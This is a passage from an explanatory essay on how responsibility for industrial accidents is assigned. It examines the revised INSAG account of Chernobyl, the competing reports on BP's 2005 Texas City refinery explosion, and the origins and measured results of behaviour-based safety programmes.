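The group also withdrew its statement that the fall to 30 megawatts was an operator's error. It cited the commission's view that the cause was unknown and a private message in which Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, said that the control system had not worked properly. However, the commission described an unexplained disturbance in one passage and wrote in another that the control engineer had failed to correct an imbalance quickly enough.

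The operators ran eight main cooling pumps instead of the usual six, which no document prohibited. Some pumps did move up to 7,500 cubic metres of water an hour, above the low-power limit of 7,000, and this remained a violation. INSAG still considered the practice unsatisfactory, because the high flow left the water entering the core close to boiling. But the commission found no evidence that the pumps had failed and thought the extra flow had, if anything, held back the rise in power.

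Another charge concerned the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core if a pipe breaks. INSAG now accepted that the chief engineer could authorise staff to disconnect it and had done so for the test. The commission disagreed and counted the disconnection as a breach of a different clause in the operating procedures. Both agreed that it had no effect on the accident. INSAG nevertheless objected that the reactor had run for about 11 hours without this protection, mostly outside the planned test, and saw this as a sign of poor safety culture.

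The most striking change concerned the turbine trip, which automatically shut down the reactor if both turbines stopped. INSAG-1 said that the staff had blocked it at 01:23:04, the second the test began, and commented: "This trip would have saved the reactor." They had actually blocked it about 40 minutes earlier, as the procedures required at such low power. The trip worked by dropping the control rods, and INSAG now thought that doing this at the start of the test might well have destroyed the reactor half a minute before the emergency button did.

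The advisers had also believed that staff disabled a trip that responds to low water in the steam-separating drums. The trip had two settings, and staff committed a technical violation by failing to switch to the stricter one, but the other remained active throughout.

INSAG did confirm that the reactor had violated the limit on the reactivity margin. The margin stood at 13.2 rods on the morning of 25 April, and the reactor ran below the limit of 15 for several hours that day. By 01:22:30 the next morning it was about 8, according to a calculation that specialists made at the Smolensk plant after the accident. The same recorded data gave 1.9 rods when they assumed a standard distribution of power in the core, and 6 to 8 when they used the real one. The commission assumed that the breach on 25 April was deliberate, although it did not contribute to the accident. The breach on the night of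 the test did contribute, because the low margin gave the emergency button its effect. Both INSAG and the commission therefore thought the violation more dangerous than INSAG had realised in 1986, but they thought the operators less culpable for it. Nobody had told the operators that the margin determined whether the emergency system would work, no instrument displayed it and no alarm sounded when it fell too low. INSAG thought it likely that the operator did not know the value during the critical part of the test.

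### What the designers knew

Engineers first observed the positive scram in November and December 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4. The reactor's scientific managers at the Kurchatov Institute called it extremely dangerous in a letter that December. They warned that a shutdown after a fall in power could add reactivity, and thought closer analysis would probably uncover other dangerous situations. They proposed redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath them and, until then, limiting how many operators could fully raise.

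In February 1984 the chief designer's institute informed all the plants with RBMK reactors that it intended to limit how far operators could withdraw the control rods. They were to raise no more than 150 rods completely and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody wrote the limit into the operating procedures, and the designers did not change the rods. INSAG reported a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and noted that they occurred at Chernobyl "in almost every detail". The limit might not have been enough, because according to the commission a plant could have observed it with a reactivity margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

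There had been an earlier warning in November 1975, when an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but the following year the ministry's specialists recommended a faster shutdown system. The design did not change, and operators at other plants never learned the real causes. The Leningrad staff had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods, as operators at Chernobyl did 11 years later.

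Shteynberg's commission took the speed of the repairs after Chernobyl as further evidence of what the designers had known. Within six weeks of the explosion, the authorities had announced extra absorbers for the core, a doubling of the minimum margin to 30 rods and a new stopping position for the raised rods, 1.2 metres inside the core. The commission observed that these measures did not fit an official account that blamed only the staff. It also argued that the reactor could have reached the same dangerous state without any operator error. If a grid fault had triggered an automatic reduction from full power, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods within about an hour, and an ordinary shutdown could then have led to a similar explosion.

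The second annexed report gave a different account. Its working group, which included the directors of the Kurchatov Institute and of the institute that designed the reactor, listed the slow rods and the positive scram among the reactor's "drawbacks", but wrote that RBMKs had run safely "in all authorized regimes". The first drawback they listed was that the reactor had no automatic protection against someone putting it into an unauthorised regime. The directors thus described a design fault as a failure to protect the reactor from its operators, much as Legasov had in Vienna.

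The commission also asked whether Chernobyl's staff were unusual. Psychologists from Prognoz, a research laboratory within the Soviet nuclear power ministry, had studied their personalities and working relations before and after the accident and compared them with staff at other plants. They found a fairly typical, mature and stable group of specialists whose qualifications were satisfactory by Soviet standards. The commission described them as "no better, but no worse" than the staff of other nuclear plants. This is evidence against blaming the accident on a careless crew. It doesn't rule out bad habits shared by staff at every Soviet plant, which a comparison between plants can't detect. The laboratory also belonged to the industry it was studying.

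### What INSAG did not withdraw

INSAG stated in 1992 that it was not retracting INSAG-1. In its catalogue entry for the new report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the IAEA also states that the group stands by its general conclusions about the causes. The advisers wrote that the "balance" of their judgement had changed. They now emphasised the reactor's design and gave less weight to the Soviet view, which they wrote had "laid blame almost entirely" on the operating staff.

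INSAG still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". Its main complaint did not depend on the 700-megawatt rule, which turned out not to exist, because the written test programme had itself specified 700 megawatts. When the staff couldn't reach that level, INSAG wrote, they "did not stop and think" but changed the conditions on the spot, with the reactor in a very different state from the one intended. INSAG considered this the most reprehensible of the operators' actions. It added that the staff had raised the control rods so far that a shutdown would have been compromised even if the rods had been soundly designed. The Soviet commission, which defended the operators on many points, agreed that the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though nobody had yet done the calculations to confirm it.

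In the same report, the group also called it "reprehensible" that people had known of the fault in the rods for so long without fixing it. The designers and their ministries had had more than two years to fix it, while the operators made their decision in under an hour, at night, without knowing what the designers knew.

INSAG kept its diagnosis of poor safety culture but applied it to more people. It concluded that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture", both at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear power, and that the deficit applied "to no lesser extent" to design, construction and regulation than to operation. This follows the top-down account of responsibility in the group's 1991 report on safety culture. The Soviet commission went further and saw the lack of safety culture "not so much on the part of the personnel"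 as among the designers and the operating organisation. It described how penalties and bonuses at nuclear plants encouraged staff to put planned production ahead of safety, and observed that no one in the Soviet Union bore full responsibility for a plant's safety. Ministries took the main decisions, reorganisations then abolished the bodies that had taken them, and the regulator belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and sold the electricity.

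The detailed passages of INSAG-7 are less even-handed than its conclusions. The section "Other deficiencies in safety culture" comes under the heading "Operator actions". The advisers blamed its first example partly on poor safety analysis and training, and they mentioned designers in the second. But both examples concern how the control room staff ran the reactor, with cooling water close to boiling in the first and nearly all the control rods raised in the second.

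### Dyatlov's objection

Dyatlov answered the revised report in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), an article for the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*. He argued that the group's account of the accident was still inaccurate. He thought that INSAG had dropped several charges but still blamed his staff for an explosion that the reactor's design had caused.

One of Dyatlov's objections was to INSAG's view that the high flow from eight pumps had brought the water entering the core so close to boiling that steam began to form at the very bottom and made the reactor unstable. According to NEI's copy of the article, he had written to the head of the IAEA in 1987 to say that this was false. The dispute matters for blame because INSAG gave running the reactor in that condition as one of its two examples of poor safety culture. The Soviet commission partly supported Dyatlov.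 It accepted that the water was only about 3°C below boiling point, but said that before the test there was steam only in the upper part of the core. Like INSAG, it thought that the state of the water had made a runaway easier, though it attributed this mainly to the low power.

Dyatlov was not a neutral witness, since he had supervised the test and been convicted for it. But he had been in the control room, and people from the institutes responsible for the reactor had written the original account. Each side's account of the rods and the pumps has to be judged by the records and calculations that support it.

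### The trial of 1987

Soviet prosecutors had acted on the first explanation long before INSAG revised it. In July 1987 a court in the town of Chernobyl tried six men, mainly for breaching safety rules at a plant where explosions were possible, and convicted them all.

| Defendant | Post | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Bryukhanov | Director of the plant | 10 years |
| Nikolai Fomin | Chief engineer | 10 years |
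| Anatoly Dyatlov | Deputy chief engineer, in charge of the test | 10 years |
| Boris Rogozhkin | Head of the plant's night shift | 5 years |
| Aleksandr Kovalenko | Head of the reactor workshop | 3 years |
| Yuri Laushkin | State safety inspector at the plant | 2 years |

None of the six defendants was an ordinary operator. Leonid Toptunov, who was at the reactor's controls, and Aleksandr Akimov, the unit's shift leader, had died of radiation sickness in May 1986. The plant's managers received the longest sentences. They could have stopped the test and were responsible for training their staff, but they had no power over the shape of the control rods or how fast the rods fell.

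The men from the plant went to prison, but no designer ever stood trial. The Politburo had, however, dismissed several senior officials in July 1986, including a deputy director of the institute that designed the reactor. The verdicts came about two months before a conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987, where Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the positive scram for the first time. Dyatlov left prison in 1990 because of ill health, two years before INSAG-7 appeared.

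### What one revised case can show

Chernobyl shows that experts with no reason to protect anyone can still accept a mistaken account centred on operators. INSAG's members came from many countries, but they went wrong because they took both the facts and the rules from the organisations whose work was in question. Some of the errors were easy to correct once someone compared the charges against the operators with the plant's procedures. Investigators of other accidents can also check whether a rule existed, whether it applied at the time, and whether the worker could have known he was breaking it. At Chernobyl, the rule on the reactivity margin existed and applied, but the operators had little means of knowing they were breaking it.

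The case is weaker evidence that talk of safety culture leads to blaming workers. Soviet officials held the operators responsible before anyone had used the phrase "nuclear safety culture", and the advisers attached it to an explanation they had already accepted. When new facts emerged, they kept the phrase and extended it to ministries and design institutes. The phrase fitted both accounts of who was to blame and did not by itself expose the error. Exposing the error took outside analysts, who could not make the published figures add up without another source of reactivity, and Soviet engineers, who checked the design against the country's own safety standards.

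One case cannot show how often first accounts are wrong in this way. Chernobyl is known as an example because officials reopened the investigation, and the conditions were unusual. Soviet secrecy had kept the earlier warnings from the operators and from foreign experts, and the regulator's commission began work only in 1990, when criticising the state had become much less dangerous. An unrevised accident report may be accurate, or there may never have been a second inquiry with access to the same records.

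## The Texas City refinery explosion: the company's account and the outside inquiries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at a refinery in Texas City, Texas, owned by the British oil company BP, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP published its own explanation within eight weeks. An independent panel and a federal agency had each published a longer one by March 2007, whereas the second account of Chernobyl had taken six years. The three reports disagreed more about how far back to look for causes than about what had happened that morning.

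### How the column overflowed

The accident happened in the isomerisation unit, which made components that raise the octane of petrol. That morning operators were restarting part of it, a 50-metre distillation column, after a month's shutdown. The liquid at the bottom of this column is normally about 2 metres deep. According to BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), the night shift filled it to the top of the range its gauge could measure, about 3 metres, when the written procedure called for half that reading. The day shift then pumped in more liquid for three hours with the outlet closed, and heated the contents faster and to a higher temperature than the procedure allowed. A flow meter wrongly showed liquid leaving the column, which may have misled the operator at the control board.

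The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, calculated that at 13:04 the liquid in the column was 48 metres high while the control system displayed 2.4 metres. About ten minutes later, the pressure opened the column's relief valves. Liquid rushed into a blowdown drum, a 1950s vessel whose stack opened straight to the air, and witnesses saw it come out of the top like a geyser. It formed a vapour cloud, which ignited, possibly from a truck engine.

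Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* reported that all 15 people who died were in or near temporary trailers. The trailers were offices for contractors working on a different unit, and the nearest was less than 50 metres from the drum. Nobody had told the people inside that a start-up was under way, and nobody sounded the evacuation alarm.

### BP's first account

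BP released its interim report on 17 May 2005. An executive from outside the refining business led the investigation, and the team included three union members from the refinery. Under its terms of reference, the team was to keep generally to the circumstances leading to the incident and "avoid doing a general safety audit". This brief allowed the team to reconstruct two shifts in great detail but gave it little reason to ask about the refinery's budget.

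They identified four critical factors. Two were the loss of control over the column and the conduct of the people running it. Operators had skipped several steps of the start-up procedure. The day supervisor arrived late and left before 11:00 because of a family matter, and the staff later disagreed about who had been in charge. The other two were the trailers and the drum, neither of which operators had chosen. In 1995 and again in 2002, the refinery had passed up chances to pipe releases from the column to a flare, which burns them off. Inspectors found in 2003 that plates inside the drum had corroded and collapsed, and the refinery decided not to repair them.

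BP's team also found rule-breaking outside the control room. Every trailer in the area was in place before the refinery had completed its own approval process. A superintendent had certified in early March that the unit's procedures were current, but one procedure told staff to test the column at a pressure higher than the one at which its relief valves opened. The refinery had lowered the valves' opening pressure in 2003 because corrosion had thinned the column's wall. Operators controlled the pressure with a vent valve that the procedure did not specify, a local practice that had developed after engineers modified the column in 1998.

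BP told the press little of this. Cordeiro and Resnick-Ault (2005), reporting for Dow Jones, quoted Ross Pillari, the president of BP Products North America, as saying that the explosion would not have occurred if the unit's managers had supervised the start-up properly or its operators had followed procedures. He apologised for "our mistakes" and promised compensation. He said the hazard review for the trailers had not recognised that "multiple failures by ISOM unit personnel" could send so much liquid to the stack. On this account, the planners' error was to expect too much of the operators, much as Valery Legasov had said in Vienna of the reactor's designers.

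BP announced that it would discipline the supervisors and hourly workers who had run the unit on 22 and 23 March, with penalties ranging from warnings to dismissal. Petroleum News' *BP accepts responsibility for explosion* (2005) quoted Pillari as saying that the company could not ignore their failures. Oil & Gas Journal titled its report *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion*. Gary Beevers, a regional director of the workers' union, replied, "Blaming workers doesn't solve the problem of unsafe conditions in that refinery."

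The company's reasoning depended on separating what caused the explosion from what made it worse. Its investigators wrote that following the procedure would have prevented the accident, whereas a flare would only have reduced its severity. That may be right about the explosion, but the same operator mistakes would probably have killed none of the 15 if the trailers had been empty or somewhere else. The team's recommendations were more even-handed than BP's publicity. They included removing the drum and keeping the trailers empty, both at the top of the hierarchy of controls, and staffing plans that took account of fatigue. BP's final report, released in December 2005, added a number of root causes to the interim account, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006).

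### What the federal investigators added

The CSB's staff interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The agency's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* blamed the whole corporation. The CSB found that over the six years before the explosion, BP executives had made major spending cuts without assessing their effect on safety at Texas City. The final report covers budget cuts, staffing, operator training and the effects of 12-hour shifts, and one heading names a key risk for 2005 as "Texas City kills someone". The investigators also examined the screen from which the board operator ran the column, which showed the liquid leaving the unit but not the liquid going in.

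CSB investigators then compared the fatal start-up with 19 earlier ones. CSB's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), a presentation to a public meeting in Texas City, reported that departures from the procedure had been common and that supervisors and managers had not corrected them. This is the most important addition to BP's list of skipped steps. If earlier crews had skipped steps too, dismissing one crew would leave the practice in place. The practice was still unsafe, and an operator who fills a column for three hours with the outlet shut has made a serious mistake. But as with Hopkins's "casual compliance", the breaches need explaining, and here the explanation includes an out-of-date procedure and years in which nobody objected.

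BP's own team had noticed the same weakness in how the refinery learned from accidents. They checked the records of earlier fires and leaks on the unit and found that the refinery's corrective actions had focused on training and procedures, and that it had done little to examine how it ran the plant.

At its news conference, the CSB also said that BP as a whole had a "broken safety culture", as Dittrick (2007) reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The agency asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, and made recommendations to the industry's standards body, the regulator and the union. By 2025 it had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). When an explosion struck the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, in 2018, the refinery had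 required blast-resistant trailers for its contractors since 2013, as the agency had recommended to the industry after Texas City.

### Personal safety and process safety

In August 2005 the CSB urged BP to commission an independent review of safety management and culture at its five US refineries. BP set up and paid for a panel of 11 people under James Baker, a former Secretary of State, and the CSB's chairman later praised the panel's independence. The Baker Panel published its report in January 2007 (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The panel had no mandate to find the causes of the explosion. Its central finding was that BP had made a mistake in how it measured safety.

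The panel wrote that BP had emphasised personal safety, the prevention of everyday injuries such as falls, and had improved it significantly. But it said BP had not emphasised process safety, the prevention of explosions, leaks and other major accidents in a plant. In the passage Izundu quotes, the panel added that BP "mistakenly interpreted" its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

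Everyday injuries and process accidents, such as explosions, have different causes. Handrails, gloves and reminders to watch one's step prevent minor injuries, but they don't stop a relief drum from corroding. A refinery can therefore reduce its injury rate while neglecting its equipment, and a manager who looks only at that rate will think safety is improving.

Major accidents are also too rare for a refinery's record of them to show how likely one is. A refinery with a 2 per cent chance of a major explosion each year has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. If poor maintenance doubles the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is still about 66 per cent. Managers therefore cannot tell from such a record whether the yearly risk is 2 or 4 per cent. Injuries happen often enough to produce a figure every month, which makes the injury rate attractive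 to executives even though it does not measure the risk of a major accident.

Texas City had other warning signs before the disaster. An explosion forced an evacuation in March 2004, and two workers died that September when superheated water escaped from a pipe. The isomerisation unit itself had a leak in February 2005 and a fire in March. The CSB's final report has a section on how process safety performance "declines further in 2004". BP's interim team had also asked the refinery to manage safety by tracking warning signs of catastrophe, such as fires and process upsets, instead of counting slips and falls.

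The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in the United States, had also relied on injury rates. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported that the CSB criticised OSHA's national focus on inspecting sites where those rates were high. The two deaths in 2004 did put BP on an internal OSHA list of employers due for closer scrutiny, but the explosion happened before inspectors had returned.

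### Culture framing directed at the board

The Baker Panel's report is the best-known case of the idea of safety culture being applied to senior leaders. Silbey counted more than 390 uses of the phrase "safety culture" in the report and calls it perhaps the quintessence of such talk. Yet the panel held the corporate board responsible for establishing safety as a core value. It concluded that BP had "not provided effective process safety leadership" (quoted in EHS Today, *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*, 2007). It also asked the board to monitor safety performance and report on it publicly.

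Silbey credits the panel with describing systemic problems, including underfunded plants and so many separate safety initiatives that they overloaded managers and workers. She instead criticises BP for relying on attitude surveys in its own inquiry. That criticism does not fit the interim report of May 2005, which rests mainly on 73 witness interviews, logbooks and recorded process data. Only some of what BP did after the accident can be described as measuring attitudes.

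She also objects that BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, although staff were tired at all five refineries, including those without a major accident. That comparison shows only that fatigue alone is not enough to cause an explosion, and it could still have contributed at Texas City. Her stronger point is that the panel traced the fatigue to a policy of meeting production needs through routine overtime instead of hiring, and operators cannot change that policy.

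The contrast between the reports is evidence against the simple claim that talk of culture leads to blaming workers. BP's interim report hardly mentioned culture, and the company used it to justify disciplining the unit's staff. The panel wrote about culture on almost every page and blamed the leadership. Each group's assignment seems to have mattered more than its vocabulary. BP told its team to avoid a general audit, and the team mostly found errors in the control room. The panel found failures in corporate oversight, which it had been asked to examine. Its members were also outsiders, whom BP had appointed under pressure from a federal agency. A company's own safety department would find it harder to write the same report.

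### Who lost their jobs

BP also examined its managers' conduct in a report it meant to keep confidential. A team of executives and lawyers completed the report, known as the Management Accountability Project, in February 2007. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), the team placed four men in the highest tier of accountability: the head of refining, the vice-president for US refining, the Texas City refinery manager and the manager responsible for the isomerisation unit. It recommended that BP end the employment of all four "on fair and just terms". A Texas judge ordered the report's release that spring.

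By then BP had dismissed six refinery workers, and the team wrote that they fully agreed with the dismissals. They held the unit's staff clearly responsible for mistakes "at the root of the explosion", and management "ultimately responsible" for priorities and resources. Safety investigators usually use "root" for causes that predate the last shift. The team applied a similar distinction to John Manzoni, the chief executive of refining and marketing. They found that he had not given process safety the same priority as commercial matters, but concluded that this had not contributed to the fundamental root causes. They placed him in the second tier and did not call for his dismissal.

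| Account | Who or what caused it | Who has to change | Who is penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's interim report and statements, May 2005 | The unit's operators and supervisors, with trailers and drum making it worse | Operators, supervisors, refinery managers and engineers | Staff who ran the unit on 22 and 23 March |
| Baker Panel, January 2007 | Outside its mandate, though it faulted BP's leadership on process safety | The board and senior executives | Nobody |
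| BP's accountability report, February 2007 | Mistakes by the unit's staff, within priorities set by management | Individual accountability was its subject, not reform | Six workers already dismissed, and four managers it said should go |
| CSB's final report, March 2007 | Deficiencies at all levels of BP, including spending cuts | The board, the refinery, the regulator, the industry and the union | Nobody, since the agency cannot impose penalties |

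The two outside inquiries gave the fullest account of management's part in the explosion but penalised no one, and only BP could dismiss people. BP announced discipline for the unit's staff less than eight weeks after the explosion, but its recommendation about the four managers took nearly two years. When the report became public in May 2007, one of the four had resigned and the other three still worked for BP, according to the Associated Press (2007).

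Changes in BP's senior management are hard to interpret as penalties for the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that BP had replaced Pillari in 2006. The group's chief executive, John Browne, resigned on 1 May 2007 because he had lied to a judge about his private life. Prosecutors did charge individual BP employees after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

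## Behaviour-based safety: method, claims and measured results

Employers who use behaviour-based safety try to change what workers do before an accident happens, whereas BP disciplined the staff of the isomerisation unit after the explosion at Texas City. Consultants have often justified these programmes by claiming that workers' own acts cause most accidents. The claim goes back to figures published in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, the engineer who created the domino model.

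### Heinrich's 88 per cent

In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of accidents to the unsafe acts of persons, 10 per cent to unsafe machines or physical conditions, and 2 per cent to unpreventable causes. He had studied 75,000 cases in the late 1920s, 12,000 taken at random from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. Erickson (2011), in *Challenging Heinrich's focus on behaviors*, points out that supervisors had filled in the accident reports behind Heinrich's conclusions. A supervisor who reported that a machine had no guard was criticising his own department, and perhaps his employer, so it was safer to write that the worker had been careless.

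Heinrich's way of counting also affected the result. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) quotes the rule from the later editions of Heinrich's book, which charged each accident either to a person's unsafe act or to a mechanical condition, never to both. Manuele, a retired safety consultant, compares this with a count from Pennsylvania that allowed several causes. In 1953, 92 per cent of the non-fatal injuries reported there involved a hazardous condition and 93 per cent involved an unsafe act, so at least 85 per cent must have involved both. If only one cause had been allowed, a clerk who picked the act whenever there was one would have blamed workers for 93 per cent of these injuries, while a clerk who picked the condition whenever there was one would have blamed them for at most 8 per cent.

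Heinrich knew that other researchers found both kinds of cause about equally often. He still advised investigators to settle on "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause", and telling a worker to be careful is usually easier than rebuilding a machine. He wrote that the chief burden of preventing accidents rests on the employer, but he considered psychology fundamental to prevention and thought employers should apply it to their employees.

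Nobody can now check Heinrich's work. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports Manuele's complaint that the original files do not exist. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele also doubts that the files could have supported Heinrich's figures, because when he helped clients set up computer systems for analysing accidents, he found that insurance claim forms rarely had a space for causes.

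Manuele favours a rule associated with the quality-management writer W. Edwards Deming that attributes 85 per cent of the problems in any operation to the system, which managers control, and 15 per cent to the worker. He says that reading more than 1,700 incident reports led him to a comparable conclusion. He also says that about 80 per cent of those reports had inadequate information about causes, so they can't establish a percentage for managers either.

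His better argument, which doesn't rely on a percentage, is the case of a worker who died of toxic gas after entering an enclosed area without doing the required test. Management had earlier refused to replace a failing alarm and had cut the maintenance staff by a third, and supervisors had let people skip the test. An investigator who followed Heinrich's rule could stop at the skipped test and never examine what management and supervisors had done.

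People selling insurance and safety programmes have repeated figures close to the 88 per cent. A specialist named Main told Safety+Health about an insurance broker whose sales pitch to managers claimed that unsafe acts cause 85 to 95 per cent of accidents. Main worried that such claims let senior managers avoid responsibility, since they could blame workers and simply buy insurance. Thomas Krause, a psychologist whose consultancy sells behaviour-based programmes, gave a figure of 80 to 90 per cent in a 1990 book. By 2005 he was writing, in a passage that Manuele quotes, that this division of causes between behaviour and equipment "is not useful, and in fact can be harmful".

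Heinrich's second ratio gives employers a reason to count small lapses. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the serious ones in proportion. Manuele notes that Heinrich changed his description of the 330 accidents between editions without explanation. In 1931 they had "the same cause", but by the third edition they were of the same kind and involved the same person. Manuele gives the example of a builder who steps backwards into an open shaft on the tenth floor, and who by Heinrich's ratio would have ten chances in eleven of escaping injury.

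### How a programme works

Krause (2001), in *Moving to the 2nd Generation in Behavior-Based Safety*, traces the method to several groups who were applying behavioural psychology to industrial safety around 1980. He believes two Procter & Gamble employees, Gene Earnest and Jim Palmer, coined the name. In his first programmes, supervisors learned the method and applied it to the people under them. From 1986, as his clients took up total quality management, workers began to run the programmes and observe one another.

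A steering committee at the plant first chooses the critical behaviours, those that have exposed workers to injury in the past. It defines each one precisely enough for different observers to mark it the same way, and puts the definitions on a card. Volunteers trained to observe and give feedback watch colleagues at work, mark each behaviour as safe or at risk, talk to the people they have watched, and ask what prevented anyone from working safely. The committee collects the cards, posts the percentage of safe acts, and plans how to fix recurring problems. Some employers add prizes or raffle tickets. Krause prefers feedback alone, because prizes lead workers to change their behaviour for the sake of the reward.

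The method rests on a model from behavioural psychology, in which an antecedent prompts an act and a consequence makes the act more or less likely next time. Cooper (2009), in *Behavioral Safety Interventions*, gives the example of a worker who improvises a tool because the proper one is unavailable, and keeps doing so because it saves time. At the invented bakery with the unguarded rollers, the antecedents are a jam, a late order and a missing guard. The behaviour is reaching in, and the usual consequence is that the worker saves six minutes and is unhurt. A manager who uses the model could remove an antecedent by fitting the guard, or add a consequence by having a colleague praise workers who switch off the machine, which costs less.

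Suppose the bakery starts a programme. In the first month its observers record 40 acts:

| Critical behaviour | Safe | At risk | Percentage safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the rollers before clearing a jam | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| Keeps the walkway clear | 12 | 0 | 100 |
| Wears gloves at the slicer | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| Gets help to lift heavy sacks | 7 | 3 | 70 |
| All behaviours | 30 | 10 | 75 |

The percentage safe is the number of safe acts divided by the number of acts observed, so the first score is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. The observers give feedback, and in the second month everybody wears gloves and gets help with the sacks. If the bakers clear jams as before, the score rises to 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent, but the risk of a crushed hand is the same. A committee that watches only the total will think that the bakery has become safer. It would have to read the first row to see that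 the bakers cleared six of the eight jams unsafely, and to ask why.

If the bakery then fits the guard, the bakers can no longer reach into moving rollers, and the committee can delete the first row. The score would improve without any worker becoming more careful.

### The first controlled trial

One of the earliest trials took place at a bakery. Judi Komaki, a psychologist then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was studying performance at work, and according to Krause, a student suggested his family's business, whose managers were concerned about safety. *A behavioral approach to occupational safety* (Komaki, Barwick and Scott, 1978) describes 25 weeks of observation in two departments. The researchers explained the desired behaviours to the staff, presented these behaviours visually, and gave frequent feedback.

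Komaki and colleagues started the programme in one department before the other, a design called a multiple baseline. If safe behaviour rises in each department only after the programme starts there, an event that affected the whole plant cannot easily explain both rises. The proportion of safe acts rose from 70 to 96 per cent in one department and from 78 to 99 per cent in the other. When they withdrew the programme, it fell back to 71 and 72 per cent.

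This is good evidence that feedback changed what people did. It is also evidence against the idea that the programme had improved workers' attitudes, because better attitudes would hardly have vanished as soon as the feedback stopped. But the experiment measured behaviour in two departments of one firm, which doesn't show whether workers suffered fewer injuries. The company later resumed the programme and its injury rate continued to fall, though there was no comparison group for that period.

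### Results from the consultants' clients

Most of the large reported reductions in injuries come from firms that sell the method. In 1999 Krause, Seymour and Sloat published a comparison of injury rates before and after the programme began at 73 sites, which they followed for up to five years. Krause reports that rates fell from their earlier level by an average of 26 per cent in the first year and 69 per cent by the fifth. He says results were equally good at union and non-union sites and at large and small ones. When he wrote this, he was chief executive of Behavioral Science Technology, the consultancy he had co-founded.

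A fall of 69 per cent is too large for the general trend to explain. Manuele cites insurance statistics showing that the frequency of compensation claims by American workers fell by 54.7 per cent from 1991 to 2008, or between 4 and 5 per cent a year. At that rate an ordinary firm would have about a fifth fewer claims after five years. Other explanations are harder to rule out. An employer may hire a safety consultant after an unusually bad year. If a plant that averages 10 injuries a year had 15 in that year, a return to its average would look like a reduction of a third. The five-year results also come only from sites that kept their programmes going, and managers tend to keep programmes that seem to work.

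*Behavior-based safety 2022* (2022) is the most recent study of this kind. Its data come from clients of DEKRA, an inspection and consulting company whose product, the Behavioral Accident Prevention Process, has the same name that Krause's firm had used for its own. The researchers compared the 24 months before the programme with the 36 months after it at 88 sites. Average injuries were 25 per cent lower in the first year, 34 per cent lower at the end of the second and 42 per cent lower at the end of the third.

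The researchers allowed for a common trend and for the number of workers at each site, and tested whether randomly chosen start dates would produce the same result. These checks make the study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. But they chose the 88 sites from a database with injury records for 2,154, and only sites with all 60 months of data qualified. An employer who gave up the programme after a year would probably not have been in the sample. The researchers declare no conflict of interest, though they draw on DEKRA's internal studies and its experience with clients.

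Francisco Brahm of the London Business School, who did the statistical work for the DEKRA study, has also run an experiment with two colleagues. Brahm, Loch and Riquelme registered the design in advance in *The Evolution of Voluntary Cooperation in Firms* (2017). At four sites of a large retail company, they would randomly divide employees into groups and assign randomly chosen observers to those groups. Observers had not previously belonged to such groups. *The Breakdown and Recovery of Cooperation in Large Groups* (Brahm, Loch and Riquelme, 2020) reports that with the groups, observers put in more effort, and risky behaviour and accidents fell.

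Random assignment deals with the worry about which employers choose to take part, but the researchers varied only how a company organised its observers and did not compare the programme with having none. They wanted to know why cooperation fades in big groups. In their 2022 version, *Cooperation in Large Organizations*, they conclude from a large archive of records that workers' cooperation reduces accidents but weakens as more people join in. Similarly, the DEKRA study found that sites where between 4 and 8 per cent of employees acted as observers did better than sites with more. Brahm analysed the data for that study as well, so the two results are not independent.

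| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Who took part | Commercial interest | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komaki and colleagues, 1978 | Two departments with staggered starts, then withdrawal | One bakery whose managers were concerned about safety | None apparent | Observed safe acts |
| Krause, Seymour and Sloat, 1999 | Each site before and after | 73 sites that had adopted the method | Krause's firm sold it | Recorded injuries |
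| *Behavior-based safety 2022* | Each site before and after, allowing for a common trend | 88 DEKRA clients with five years of records | DEKRA sells the programme | Recorded injuries |
| Brahm and colleagues, 2020 | Different ways of organising observers, at random | Four sites of one retailer | Academic researchers, one of whom analysed DEKRA's data | Observers' effort, risky behaviour and accidents |

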